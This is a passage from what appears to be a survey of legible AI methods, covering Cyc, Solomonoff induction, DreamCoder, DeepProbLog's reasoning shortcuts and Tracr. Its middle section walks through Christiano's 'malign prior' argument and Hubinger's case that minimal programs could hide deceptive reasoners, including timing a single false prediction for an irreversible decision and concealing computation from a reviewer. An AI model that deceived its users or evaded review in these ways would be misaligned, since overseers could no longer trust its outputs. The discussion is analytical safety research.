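Liu concludes that Cyc failed. The hand-written knowledge was meant to let the system learn by itself, and Lenat repeatedly predicted that this would begin within a few years. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was approaching the point at which it could support learning and language understanding. Liu finds no sign that it ever learned independently on the scale Lenat had promised. He also judges that Cycorp's known commercial work used standard methods from expert systems and databases, much like services sold by larger companies.

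Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of relying on neural networks alone, saw more value in Cyc. They conceded that its knowledge was often too narrow, that it was often too slow, and that it handled language less well than ChatGPT. But they argued that Cyc, unlike language models, could show its reasoning. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a claim, for example, it cited a convincing journal article that did not exist. They wanted to combine the two, using Cyc to check a language model's claims and supply justifications. Their examples of mistakes come from 2023 chatbots and are weak evidence about current models. Their argument about showing reasoning does not depend on those mistakes, because a language model's account of its reasoning is more generated text, not a record of how it reached the answer, even when the answer is right.

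Their best example is a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes had produced many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain led from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early-onset osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient should have slightly raised levels of a form of vitamin D, so researchers could test the explanation by checking the database. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a simpler commercial use. Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing partly because an organisational chart indicated that two people had once sat next to each other, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. An investigator can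 immediately judge whether to accept that inference.

All of these success stories come from people involved with Cyc or selling it, and outsiders could rarely check them. According to Liu, Cyc never took part in public benchmarks. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc, but it later removed most of the technical documentation from the web and then withdrew OpenCyc itself in 2017. Critics had to rely largely on what the project published. Copeland's *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), for example, examined the solutions that Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had published to four problems, including causality and reasoning from inconsistent beliefs, and found them "disappointingly weak". The secrecy also limits Liu's case, because a lack of public evidence counts less against Cyc than a failed test would. But Cycorp could have published results at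 any time, so the burden of proof is on Cyc's defenders.

### Capability and legibility at scale

Cyc's record on capability counts heavily against Lenat's original plan. Lenat first estimated that Cyc would start learning mostly by itself at about a million assertions and later, according to Liu, at about ten million. Cyc passed both thresholds without doing so. A defender could reply that it never reached 100 million axioms, but that figure is much higher than Lenat's own estimates. This is evidence against hand-written common sense as a route to general intelligence, but it has little bearing on systems in which a neural network writes the symbols.

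Although Cyc fell short of its goals, people could still understand its individual assertions and arguments, but not the knowledge base as a whole. At ten seconds each, reading 30 million assertions once would take one person about 40 working years, and the reader would then have to consider how they interact. Liu recounts that Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Cyc had an assertion that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, but none that statues have to keep their shape. The assertion about bronze was correct, so rereading it would not have revealed the problem.

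Verifying a knowledge base this large is harder still. CycL is so expressive that no program can decide in every case whether a set of assertions written in it contains a contradiction, so Cyc's tools could only look for conflicts and report those they found.

There is less evidence about maintaining Cyc than about maintaining XCON, whose maintenance difficulties DEC documented. Cycorp kept extending Cyc for decades, which suggests that a small group could maintain it. But Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, partly because their work was less coherent. Like MYCIN, Cyc may have been maintainable mainly by the people who built it.

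The Cyc team could also misjudge a single CycL expression. Lenat and Marcus describe a test in which the language model GPT-3 had to translate into CycL a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in 2022. The result amazed the team, who thought for a moment that it might be nearly correct. A closer reading showed that several predicate names were wrong, nothing stood for "you", and the blue object was being touched by the date.

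## The universal prior and the argument that it can be manipulated, 1964–2026

Cyc's staff wrote its knowledge by hand, whereas in program synthesis a computer writes the program. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an idealised form of program synthesis, in which the computer considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No machine can carry it out, but theorists use it as a standard for judging real learning methods. Some have also made the strange argument that intelligent beings inside some of the programs could manipulate the method's predictions.

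### Solomonoff's prior

A prior is an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before any data come in. Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s, and a program of n bits has a weight of 2^−n, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the data begin with the string x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

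The weights make sense if you imagine tossing a coin to choose each bit of the program. The chance of producing one particular n-bit program is 2^−n, and M(x) is the chance that the machine's output will begin with x. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unread bits to the end of another program.)

To predict the bit after 0101, one compares M(01010) with M(01011). Suppose only two programs produce output beginning with 0101. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever, while the other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The 10-bit program has eight times the weight, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 8/9. If a 0 comes next, the 13-bit program drops out of the sum. Small differences in length matter a great deal, since a program 20 bits shorter than its rival has 2^20, or about a million, times the weight.

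The method also works for random data. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes hypotheses that give every finite string a probability, with the probabilities of x0 and x1 adding up to that of x. The hypothesis of a fair coin, for example, gives each string of t bits a probability of 2^−t. The only requirement is that a computer can calculate the probabilities.

### The error bound and its limits

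Suppose a program of K bits generates the data. That program alone contributes 2^−K to M(x), however long x becomes, so M(x) never falls below 2^−K. But M(x) is also the product of the probabilities the predictor gave to the bits that occurred. Whenever it gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the product shrinks by more than half, and that can happen at most K times. If K is 1,000, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, even in an endless stream of data. A similar bound holds on average for random sources. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions an argument that this is the best bound available to any prior that a computer can approximate from below.

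The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A program of n bits for one machine will also run on another if an interpreter of c bits comes first, so its length there is at most n + c. The constant c is the same for every program, and a predictor with enough data will overcome it, but c can be large. With an interpreter of 100 bits, a program's weight can differ between the two machines by a factor of about 10^30.

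More data may not help when a system acts as well as predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. They showed that a badly chosen universal machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy that keeps bringing in some reward. This works through a "dogmatic" prior, which gives high weight to the belief that any departure from the policy leads to disaster. AIXI then never tries anything else, so it never sees evidence that the belief is false. Extra exploration alleviates the problem.

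The prior is also uncomputable. Some programs run forever without printing enough to match the data, and Turing's result on halting implies that no general method can identify them all. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but it can never determine how close the estimate is.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, supplied examples and rough numbers. The argument has six steps:

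1. A short program can specify an entire universe. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, take only a few bytes, and the universal prior ignores how long a program runs.
2. Some of these universes will eventually produce intelligent beings with goals of their own.
3. A program must also specify which part of its universe to print, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. Some of the beings may work out their own physics, realise that programs containing them belong to the prior, and take control of the places that such programs are most likely to print.
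4. They look for other universes in which somebody is using the prior to make an important decision. They then reproduce the data that this person has observed, which keeps their program in the sum.
5. When the decision arrives, they change the output to whatever will make the person act in their interests.
6. Their program may be shorter than the honest one, and in that case it will dominate the prediction.

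The sixth step is surprising, because both programs have to produce the same data. An honest program might describe our universe and then pick out one camera in it, which takes enough bits to rule out countless other things, such as a point inside a star. The beings have a much shorter list of targets, since they imitate only data that feed into important decisions. That list may still be long, and giving one target a 2^−n share of their effort reduces its weight as much as adding n bits to the program would.

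### Counting the bits

Xu estimates that specifying the beings' universe takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He allows 6 bytes for the Game of Life in the most favourable language, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the rule about what to print, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total. The 8-byte figure is the least secure, because it requires some pattern within an 8-by-8 square to develop into intelligent life. His evidence is that a pattern of 10 cells can grow forever and one of 12 cells can copy itself in a related automaton, but both are far from being a civilisation.

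Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all other universes and decisions saves 30 to 40 bits, much less than the 128 bits needed to specify the universe, so most of the saving has to come from ignoring places where nobody uses the prior. Xu suggests that a full description of the decision-maker's situation would take at least a megabyte, or eight million bits, though he admits that this estimate is somewhat circular.

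Suppose the total saving is 148 bits. The beings' program is then effectively 20 bits shorter than the honest one and has about a million times its weight. Both programs have matched every observation so far, so the honest program contributes about one part in a million to the next prediction, and the beings control the rest. If the saving is only 108 bits, the honest program has the million-fold advantage and the beings have almost no influence on the prediction. A 40-bit difference in the saving therefore reverses the result, and Xu's own figures for the saving range from 30 bits to eight million.

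Critics have rightly complained that these estimates are too informal to support the conclusion. The length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. The sixth step might be true, but nobody has established it.

### Whether the beings could do it

The third step is also difficult, because the beings can't observe which part of their universe the program prints, and most of the simple choices may be out of their reach. For example, a program that prints one cell from the very beginning will have printed a great deal before any life evolves. Christiano answers, and Xu repeats, that honest programs have the same difficulty, since a camera on Earth is also complicated to pick out and nobody built it with a universal machine in mind. The beings only have to make themselves easier to pick out than the camera, and they can work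 on many possible outputs at once. This is a fair answer, but it depends on a comparison between two unknown quantities.

Rival civilisations might also push the same prediction in different directions and cancel one another out. Xu replies that the simplest civilisation may have most of the weight, since weight falls exponentially with program length. If a hundred civilisations had equal weight, each could act on a random one percent of occasions and leave the rest to the others.

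The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a deeper objection to the fourth step in 2024. The universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it, and the beings can't simulate anyone who does. They therefore can't work out what to do with their influence over it. They can only study people who use a practical substitute, which has to favour programs that finish quickly. A program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow, so the substitute gives the beings almost no weight.

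One reply is that the beings don't need an exact simulation. An expert who competes with nine others to advise a government can guess what will impress the officials without simulating the government. Many kinds of influence work this way, but nostalgebraist doubts that this one does. The beings' approximation would have to include a predictor that runs programs like their own, which contain beings who are approximating the predictor, and so on. Small errors at each level might change the outcome completely. Nobody has specified the approximation precisely enough to settle the dispute.

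### A bounded number of errors, at any time

The error bound seems to limit the damage. If the data contradict a prediction made by the beings' program, that program drops out of the sum. With enough data, the total number of bad predictions stays within the K of the correct program, whatever the beings intend.

But the bound limits only how many errors occur, not when they occur or how much harm they do. Beings who want influence would predict perfectly for years, then use their one false prediction on an irreversible decision. In the comments on Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one participant argued that the bound rules out such programs, and another correctly replied that they could time their errors. The bound is reassuring for weather forecasts, where each mistake does little harm and is discovered the next day, but much less so for a single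 irreversible choice. It also assumes that the data come from a computable source, which excludes any world that reacts to the predictions of an uncomputable predictor.

### Matolcsi's generalisation and Wyeth's change of mind

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi doubts that Solomonoff's prior is essential to the argument. His simpler version is a form of the simulation argument. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of situations like the predictor's, a predictor that knows this may conclude that it is probably in one, and will then expect whatever the simulators have arranged. Matolcsi finds the general simulation argument fairly strong, but has low confidence that most of the simulators would be trying to influence the predictor. If he is right, the worry applies to any sufficiently sophisticated reasoner, including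 a neural network, and gives no special reason to distrust systems that search for programs.

Cole Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because he thought predicting with the universal prior was simply good reasoning. If the prior gave substantial weight to the possibility of a simulation, people should too, and there was no manipulation to worry about. He changed his mind, in part, after several conversations at a conference. Wyeth now points out that Solomonoff's method has no built-in expectation that its data will come from a computer inside the universe it is predicting. Its hypotheses need extra bits to specify that the observations come from a robot's sensors instead of a random dust cloud, which people would regard as obvious. The method may therefore give too much weight to hypotheses about simulators that account for this fact in fewer bits.

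Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe has to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power to spare. Its inhabitants have to care a great deal about influencing other universes, and may need to coordinate with rivals. The predictor has to be able to reason about them. Wyeth compares the argument to a proof of God's existence from the fact that one is a thinking being and not a rock. He finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'" That seems about right, since many uncertain steps all have to succeed.

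### Limits on length and time

A limit on program length does not help by itself. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* considers giving equal weight to every program below some maximum length. The result barely differs from Solomonoff's, because a short program leaves room for unused code. If the maximum is N bits, there are about 2^(N−n) ways to pad a program of n bits, so a program 20 bits shorter has about a million times as many padded versions.

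A limit on running time has a larger effect. Schmidhuber (2002) objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed a "speed prior" based on the fastest way of computing them. In Xu's description, the speed prior adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, which is equivalent to dividing the program's weight by its running time. A program that takes a million times as many steps as its rival therefore loses about 20 bits of advantage, and one that takes 10^30 times as many steps loses about 100 bits.

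One commenter on Wyeth's post preferred a simple cut-off that gives equal weight to all programs below a fixed length and running time. This version is computable, and a similar error bound holds against any predictor within those limits. Another commenter objected that the cut-off would also exclude an honest simulation of our universe, which is far too slow. The search would have to rely on efficient approximations. The first commenter replied that most of science does the same, but one of those approximations could be a reasoning system with goals of its own.

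The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger examined this possibility in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a post that Abram Demski's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists among the variations on Christiano's argument. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates without loops, so the smallest circuit for a task is roughly the one that does the least work, and it might therefore have no spare capacity for scheming. As Xu summarises Hubinger's argument, however, the fastest way to solve a classification problem might be to search for a neural network and then use it. Restricting the search to fast networks could take more time than it saves. The fastest program overall may therefore contain a network that does unnecessary work, some of which could serve other ends. A preference for speed therefore does not guarantee safety, though the argument does not show that fast programs are usually dangerous.

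### Real program search

Practical program synthesis is far from meeting these conditions. The mouse classifier and PROPEL's accelerator rule are both too small to contain a simulated universe. Even DreamCoder, which adds new functions to its own language as it learns, searches for short programs that solve small tasks.

A language is expressive enough if it has open-ended loops and unlimited memory, because it can then run the Game of Life. Most general-purpose programming languages qualify. Running time is a much higher barrier. If each candidate program in a search is limited to a billion steps, it could not simulate four billion years of evolution, even if each step simulated a year on a whole planet.

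The worry could apply much sooner if the programs can call a trained neural network or run a large search. A reasoner could then be one of a program's components instead of having to evolve inside it. The program would also need information about how people use its output and enough running time to act on it, and something would have to lead the search to select a reasoner with the wrong goals. Concerned designers should look at what the programs can call and how long they can run, which are much easier to determine than Kolmogorov complexity.

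### Short programs with long computations

Xu considers the objection that a deceptive program must be longer than an honest one, because it needs extra code to change its behaviour at the right moment. That would be true if somebody had written the change into the program. In Christiano's scenario, the program contains only the rules of a universe, a starting pattern and an instruction to print certain cells, and beings in that universe decide on the change after billions of simulated years. A reviewer could understand every line and find nothing suspicious, because the decision arises only when the program runs. Rule 110 is hard to predict for the same reason, although it involves no deception.

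An ordinary interpreter can hide a computation too. Xu imagines a variant of Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put normal Python code in quotation marks and pass it to `exec`, a command that runs text as code. If the variant had security features that Python lacks, these programs would bypass them, and a reviewer who knew only the variant's rules would misjudge what the programs could do.

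Program length is therefore a poor measure of legibility unless the language and the running time are also limited. Even a 16-byte program may never finish running or leave a record that anyone could read if it has no step limit. A reviewer can check whether a language allows commands like `exec`, and an operator can stop every program after a fixed number of steps, without understanding the programs. With a limit of a million steps, someone investigating a strange result could record and examine the whole run.

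## Neural perception joined to symbolic reasoning, 2018–2026

DreamCoder, a practical system from 2020, uses a neural network to decide which programs to try first, whereas Solomonoff's idealised search covers every possible program. Most of the programs DreamCoder finds are ordinary code, so a reader can look up what a symbol means. DeepProbLog, from 2018, keeps a network in the finished system to label images for a logic program, so the meaning of a symbol depends on what the network has learned.

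### How DreamCoder builds its own language

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that learns to write programs from a handful of examples, such as lists of numbers paired with their sorted versions. Like Solomonoff, they treat shorter programs as more probable, and because a program's length depends on the language, DreamCoder also extends its language as it learns. It repeats three steps:

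1. It tries to solve a set of tasks, testing first the programs that its network rates as most probable. It keeps up to five working programs per task.
2. It rewrites these programs in equivalent ways and looks for fragments that they share. A fragment becomes a new routine in the library if this reduces the total length of the library and the rewritten programs.
3. It combines library routines at random to make up practice tasks, solves them, and trains the network to predict the solutions. Half of the training data comes from these invented tasks and half from real ones.

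A better library shortens the programs that DreamCoder has to find, and a better network reduces the number it has to try. For example, DreamCoder wrote two clumsy programs, one to double each element of a list and one to subtract one from each element. It then rewrote them and discovered `map`, a standard routine that applies any function to every element. There were about 10^14 possible rewritings, and DreamCoder could search them only because it stored their common parts once.

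DreamCoder worked well on small problems. It solved 3.7 percent of 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition before learning and 79.6 percent after training on 128 other tasks, with ten minutes allowed per problem. Given numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned 93 percent of them. In the process, it built routines for vector arithmetic and a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both gravity and electrostatic force.

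### What people could read in the library

The sorting program shows most clearly how DreamCoder's library helps a reader. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest element, and used that to find the nth largest. Its final program makes five calls to library routines and amounts to "take the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on". The same program needs 32 calls in the starting language, a version Ellis and colleagues call "cryptic".

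After DreamCoder had learned to draw, its library included recognisable routines for polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any given shape around a centre. After it had learned to build towers from toy blocks, its library included recognisable routines for arches, staircases and bridges.

These are the researchers' own interpretations of their system. A stronger test would measure whether outsiders could predict what a routine does, as Kim's definition of interpretability requires. The short sorting program also depends on several layers of earlier routines, so a reader has to study those too or trust a description of them. DreamCoder keeps any routine that shortens its programs, whether or not the routine matches a concept people use. Here the routines mostly did match, perhaps because programmers and geometers also name the things they reuse.

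Still, a reader who doubts that a routine finds the largest number can open its definition and trace it to the basic operations. The same check isn't possible for the symbols DeepProbLog's network supplies.

### Learning digits from their sums

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language so that a neural network could supply some of its facts. Their main example adds two handwritten digits with a single rule:

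```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2.
```

In English, the rule is that images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is X2 + Y2. The rule uses `digit` like an ordinary fact, but its value comes from a network with about 44,000 weights that takes an image and gives a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The training examples are pairs of images labelled with the sum of their digits but not with the digits themselves.

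Suppose a pair has the label 3. Let p₂ be the probability that the first image is a 2, q₁ the probability that the second is a 1, and so on. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so the logic program calculates

P(3) = p₀q₃ + p₁q₂ + p₂q₁ + p₃q₀

If the network gives the first image a 60 percent chance of being a 2 and a 40 percent chance of being a 7, and gives the second image even chances of being a 1 or a 7, the only nonzero term in P(3) is p₂q₁. P(3) is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Since 3 is the correct sum, training should raise this probability.

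DeepProbLog calculates the gradient, which measures how much P(3) changes when each probability changes slightly. The gradient for p₂ is q₁, or 0.5, and the gradient for q₁ is p₂, or 0.6. The gradient for p₇ is zero because no pair that includes a 7 adds up to 3. The standard training algorithm for neural networks then carries these values back through the layers and adjusts the weights so that p₂ and q₁ rise. The probabilities for each image have to add up to 1, so the chance of a 7 falls. Over thousands of pairs, the network learns labels that give the correct sums.

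This system learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that predicted one of the 19 possible sums directly. After a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers, although it had trained only on single digits. The ordinary network could not handle numbers of varying length.

The addition rule is easy to read, but its use of the word `digit` doesn't guarantee that the network labels a picture of a 2 as 2, because training rewards only correct sums.

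### The exclusive-or shortcut

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system of this kind gives right answers by way of wrong labels. Exclusive-or is the simplest case. Each of two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits shown | Correct answer | Network's labels | Program's answer |
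|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The system gets every answer right while mislabeling every image. If asked to explain the second row, it would report that the first image is a 1, the second is a 0, and they differ, so the answer is 1. The reasoning is valid and the conclusion is true, but both premises are false. More training examples would not help, since the table already includes every combination, and the system would get a perfect score on a test of its answers.

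In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a review of the research on shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) count the possible shortcuts. If one network labels each image separately, the swap is the only shortcut. A network that labels both images together can label the pair 0, 0 as either 0, 0 or 1, 1, because both give the answer 0, and each of the other three pairs also has two options. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every answer right, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts.

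Addition is safer because two images of the same digit d add up to 2d, which is different for every digit, so a network that labels images separately must get every digit right to get all the sums right. This holds only if the training data include enough combinations. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can label 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct labels for these four digits.

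*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two symbols can be swapped without breaking any rule, a system can confuse them and still answer correctly. Real rules often have such symmetries. For example, a self-driving car might have a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop correctly, but it will wrongly give a red light as the reason.

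The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network. The review describes an ambulance whose rules let it cross red lights in an emergency. If it used the same network, the ambulance would drive on when pedestrians were in the road.

### How often shortcuts occur

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) tested DeepProbLog and two alternatives, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which use the rules to penalise inconsistent outputs during training. They trained each system from different random starting points until 30 runs fitted the data almost perfectly. The tasks were digit addition and three-input exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. The training data included every combination of inputs.

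All runs of all three systems learned shortcuts on exclusive-or, and between 83 and 100 percent did on addition. No runs learned shortcuts once the researchers forced the systems to label each input separately.

That remedy does not work for every number of inputs. With three inputs, swapping 0 and 1 changes every answer, so a network that uses the same labeling rule for each input would get every answer wrong if it made the swap. With two inputs, the swap changes no answers, so the shortcut in the table would remain.

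Labelling the inputs separately also failed when the training data were incomplete. In another test, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The three systems scored 85, 99 and 98 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digit labels. These are F1 scores, which fall when a system misses cases of a class or wrongly assigns cases to it.

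The most realistic test used frames from real driving scenes. DeepProbLog chose among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, by first predicting 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road was clear. It scored 71 on the actions and 39 on the concepts.

Shortcuts probably don't account for all of the missing points. Even a network trained directly on human concept labels scored only 60, partly because some of those labels were poor. The gap of about 21 points between that network and DeepProbLog is a better measure of what DeepProbLog lost by learning from the actions alone.

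These tests show that shortcuts are common in benchmarks, including some designed to provoke them, but according to the review, it is hard to tell how common they are in real applications.

### Remedies and their price in labels

The most direct remedy is to have people label the concepts as well as the answers. In the two-input exclusive-or task, one labelled image of a 0 rules out the swap if the network classifies each image separately and treats all images of a digit alike. If it classifies both images together, people must label an example of each of the four pairs, because each pair has its own wrong option. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows with the number of combinations. The 21 driving concepts have about two million combinations, although the rules exclude some of them.

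On the driving scenes, adding concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39 to 61 but lowered its action score from 71 to 68. People who only want correct actions therefore have some reason not to add the labels.

A less laborious approach is to label a few typical examples of each concept and have the network classify new images by their similarity to these prototypes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significant improvements with very few labels, including on the driving scenes. In theory, one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling everything, provided that images of different concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. This is plausible for digits but much less so for a crowded street. Marconato and colleagues report in their review that neither prototypes nor full concept labels eliminated all shortcuts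 on the driving data, though both did on simpler benchmarks.

When a system trains on several tasks at once, the additional answers can take the place of concept labels. In the 2023 experiments, systems that learned only to add a small set of digit pairs scored about zero on identifying the digits, while systems that learned to both add and multiply the same pairs scored between 98 and 100. This works if someone can find a second task that breaks the symmetry of the first, but there may be no natural one.

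Other methods need no extra labels. One requires the network to keep enough information to redraw the image, which stops it from giving two different digits the same label. It doesn't prevent the exclusive-or swap, because a network that consistently calls 0s "1" and 1s "0" has lost no information. Another method encourages the network to use all its labels about equally often, which doesn't prevent the swap either. When Marconato and colleagues tried each method alone on the incomplete addition data, neither repaired the digit labels, except that the second raised the score of Logic Tensor Networks to 54. With both methods and some concept labels, DeepProbLog scored 96 but Semantic Loss scored only 47.

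Developers can at least look for the problem before training. The tool countrss, part of a 2024 benchmark suite for shortcuts, uses a task's rules and the combinations in its data to estimate how many shortcuts the task allows. The review also describes a newer procedure that checks whether the rules leave any alternative to the intended labels. After training, developers can compare several networks that give the same answers. If the networks' labels differ, at least one network has learned a shortcut, but if the labels match, all the networks may have learned the same one.

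### Size and verification in 2025 and 2026

Systems that learn concepts through logic remain small by the standards of deep learning. *DeepProofLog* (2025), a logic-programming system, still tests digit addition with LeNet, a small classifier like the one Manhaeve and colleagues used seven years earlier, although the numbers are now longer. Even the driving benchmark involves only 21 concepts.

One obstacle is that the number of combinations to sum over can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Digit addition is manageable because each answer has at most ten possible pairs. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a compact form that reuses shared parts of the calculation, which speeds this up considerably but cannot make every case fast.

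The step from labels to answers is the best-verified part of these systems. DeepProbLog gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts the rules, whatever the input and however badly the network has learned. Semantic Loss offers no such guarantee, because it uses the rules only during training.

Even DeepProbLog's guarantee applies only to the labels its network produces, so if the network fails to detect a pedestrian, driving on complies with the rules. Researchers have also tried to prove properties stated in terms of concepts, such as that a car always stops for pedestrians, but they rely on a trained network to define "pedestrian". If that network has learned the wrong concept, the proof is valid but is about something other than pedestrians. Researchers still usually check the labels themselves by comparing them with human labels on test images.

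MYCIN's explanations left out the reasons behind its rules, but the doctors using it entered the patient's details themselves and knew what the terms meant. When a neural network supplies the facts, as in DeepProbLog, a symbolic layer can explain a decision only if its symbols refer to what their names suggest. Readable rules and correct answers do not establish this. Checking it requires comparing the network's labels with the actual contents of images like those it will process in use, including combinations missing from its training data.

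## Programs compiled into transformers and recovered from them, 2021–2026

DeepProbLog clearly separates its neural part, which labels images, from its symbolic part, which adds up the labels. Since 2021, researchers have made that separation less clear by turning programs into neural network weights and, with much more difficulty, turning weights back into programs. If researchers could recover a readable program from any trained network, they wouldn't have to replace deep learning to get legible systems.

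### Attention heads and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. These lists make up the *residual stream*. Each layer reads the lists and adds its results to them, so later layers can use what earlier ones computed.

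Two kinds of component write to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on one position at a time. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position i, the head computes a score s for every position j that it may read from, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of j = e^(score of j) / (sum of e^(score) over all readable positions)

The weights add up to 1. If four positions have equal scores and the rest have very low ones, each of the four gets a weight of about 1/4 and the rest get almost nothing. The head then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions and adds it to the list at position i. In most language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

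The scores determine where a head reads from. A separate table of weights determines what it copies from there.

### The fraction of tokens equal to "x"

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations match the components of a transformer. An elementwise operation does the same calculation at every position, as an MLP does. An attention head corresponds to a `select` followed by an `aggregate`. The `select` compares positions in pairs and produces a table of true and false values showing which positions each one reads from. The `aggregate` then averages a variable over the selected positions.

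One of their programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are equal to "x". Slightly simplified, it is:

```
is_x  = indicator(tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac  = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, all positions up to and including it. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x a c x, this gives:

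| Position | Token | `is_x` | Marks averaged | `frac` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

RASP programs can also sort a list, reverse it or check whether brackets balance. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A RASP program therefore always finishes, which avoids the open-ended computation that makes Rule 110 hard to predict.

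### How Tracr turns the program into weights

Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needed, but they left the actual weights to others. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied them. Tracr is a compiler, a tool that translates code into a form that a machine can run, and here the machine is a transformer. It handles the fraction program in six steps:

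1. It draws a graph of the program, in which the tokens feed into `is_x` and both `is_x` and the positions feed into `frac`.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. This is possible because Tracr fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input in advance.
3. It translates each operation separately. The test for "x" becomes an MLP, and the `select` and `aggregate` become an attention head.
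4. It assigns these blocks to layers, making sure that the network computes `is_x` before it needs the average.
5. It reserves a separate place in the residual stream for every variable.
6. It writes out the tables of weights.

The finished model represents each position with 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, including the token and its position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac`. Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the first attention layer and the last MLP are unused here. The first MLP writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer averages it over the earlier positions and writes the result to `frac`.

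Researchers have also compiled languages other than RASP into transformers. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses a language inspired by production systems such as MYCIN and XCON. A neural network can therefore run the kind of program that people once presented as the alternative to neural networks.

### Who can read a compiled model

Tracr's developers can read their model's residual stream because the compiler records which variable each number holds. The weights don't contain this record, so someone who received only the weights would have to discover, for example, that one of the stream's 14 numbers represents "this token is an x".

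This is fairly easy for a plain Tracr model. The stranger can run a few inputs and notice that one number is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. *Tracr* acknowledges in an appendix that this tidiness is unrealistic, and that someone could obscure a compiled model by rotating its coordinates, which spreads each variable over many numbers.

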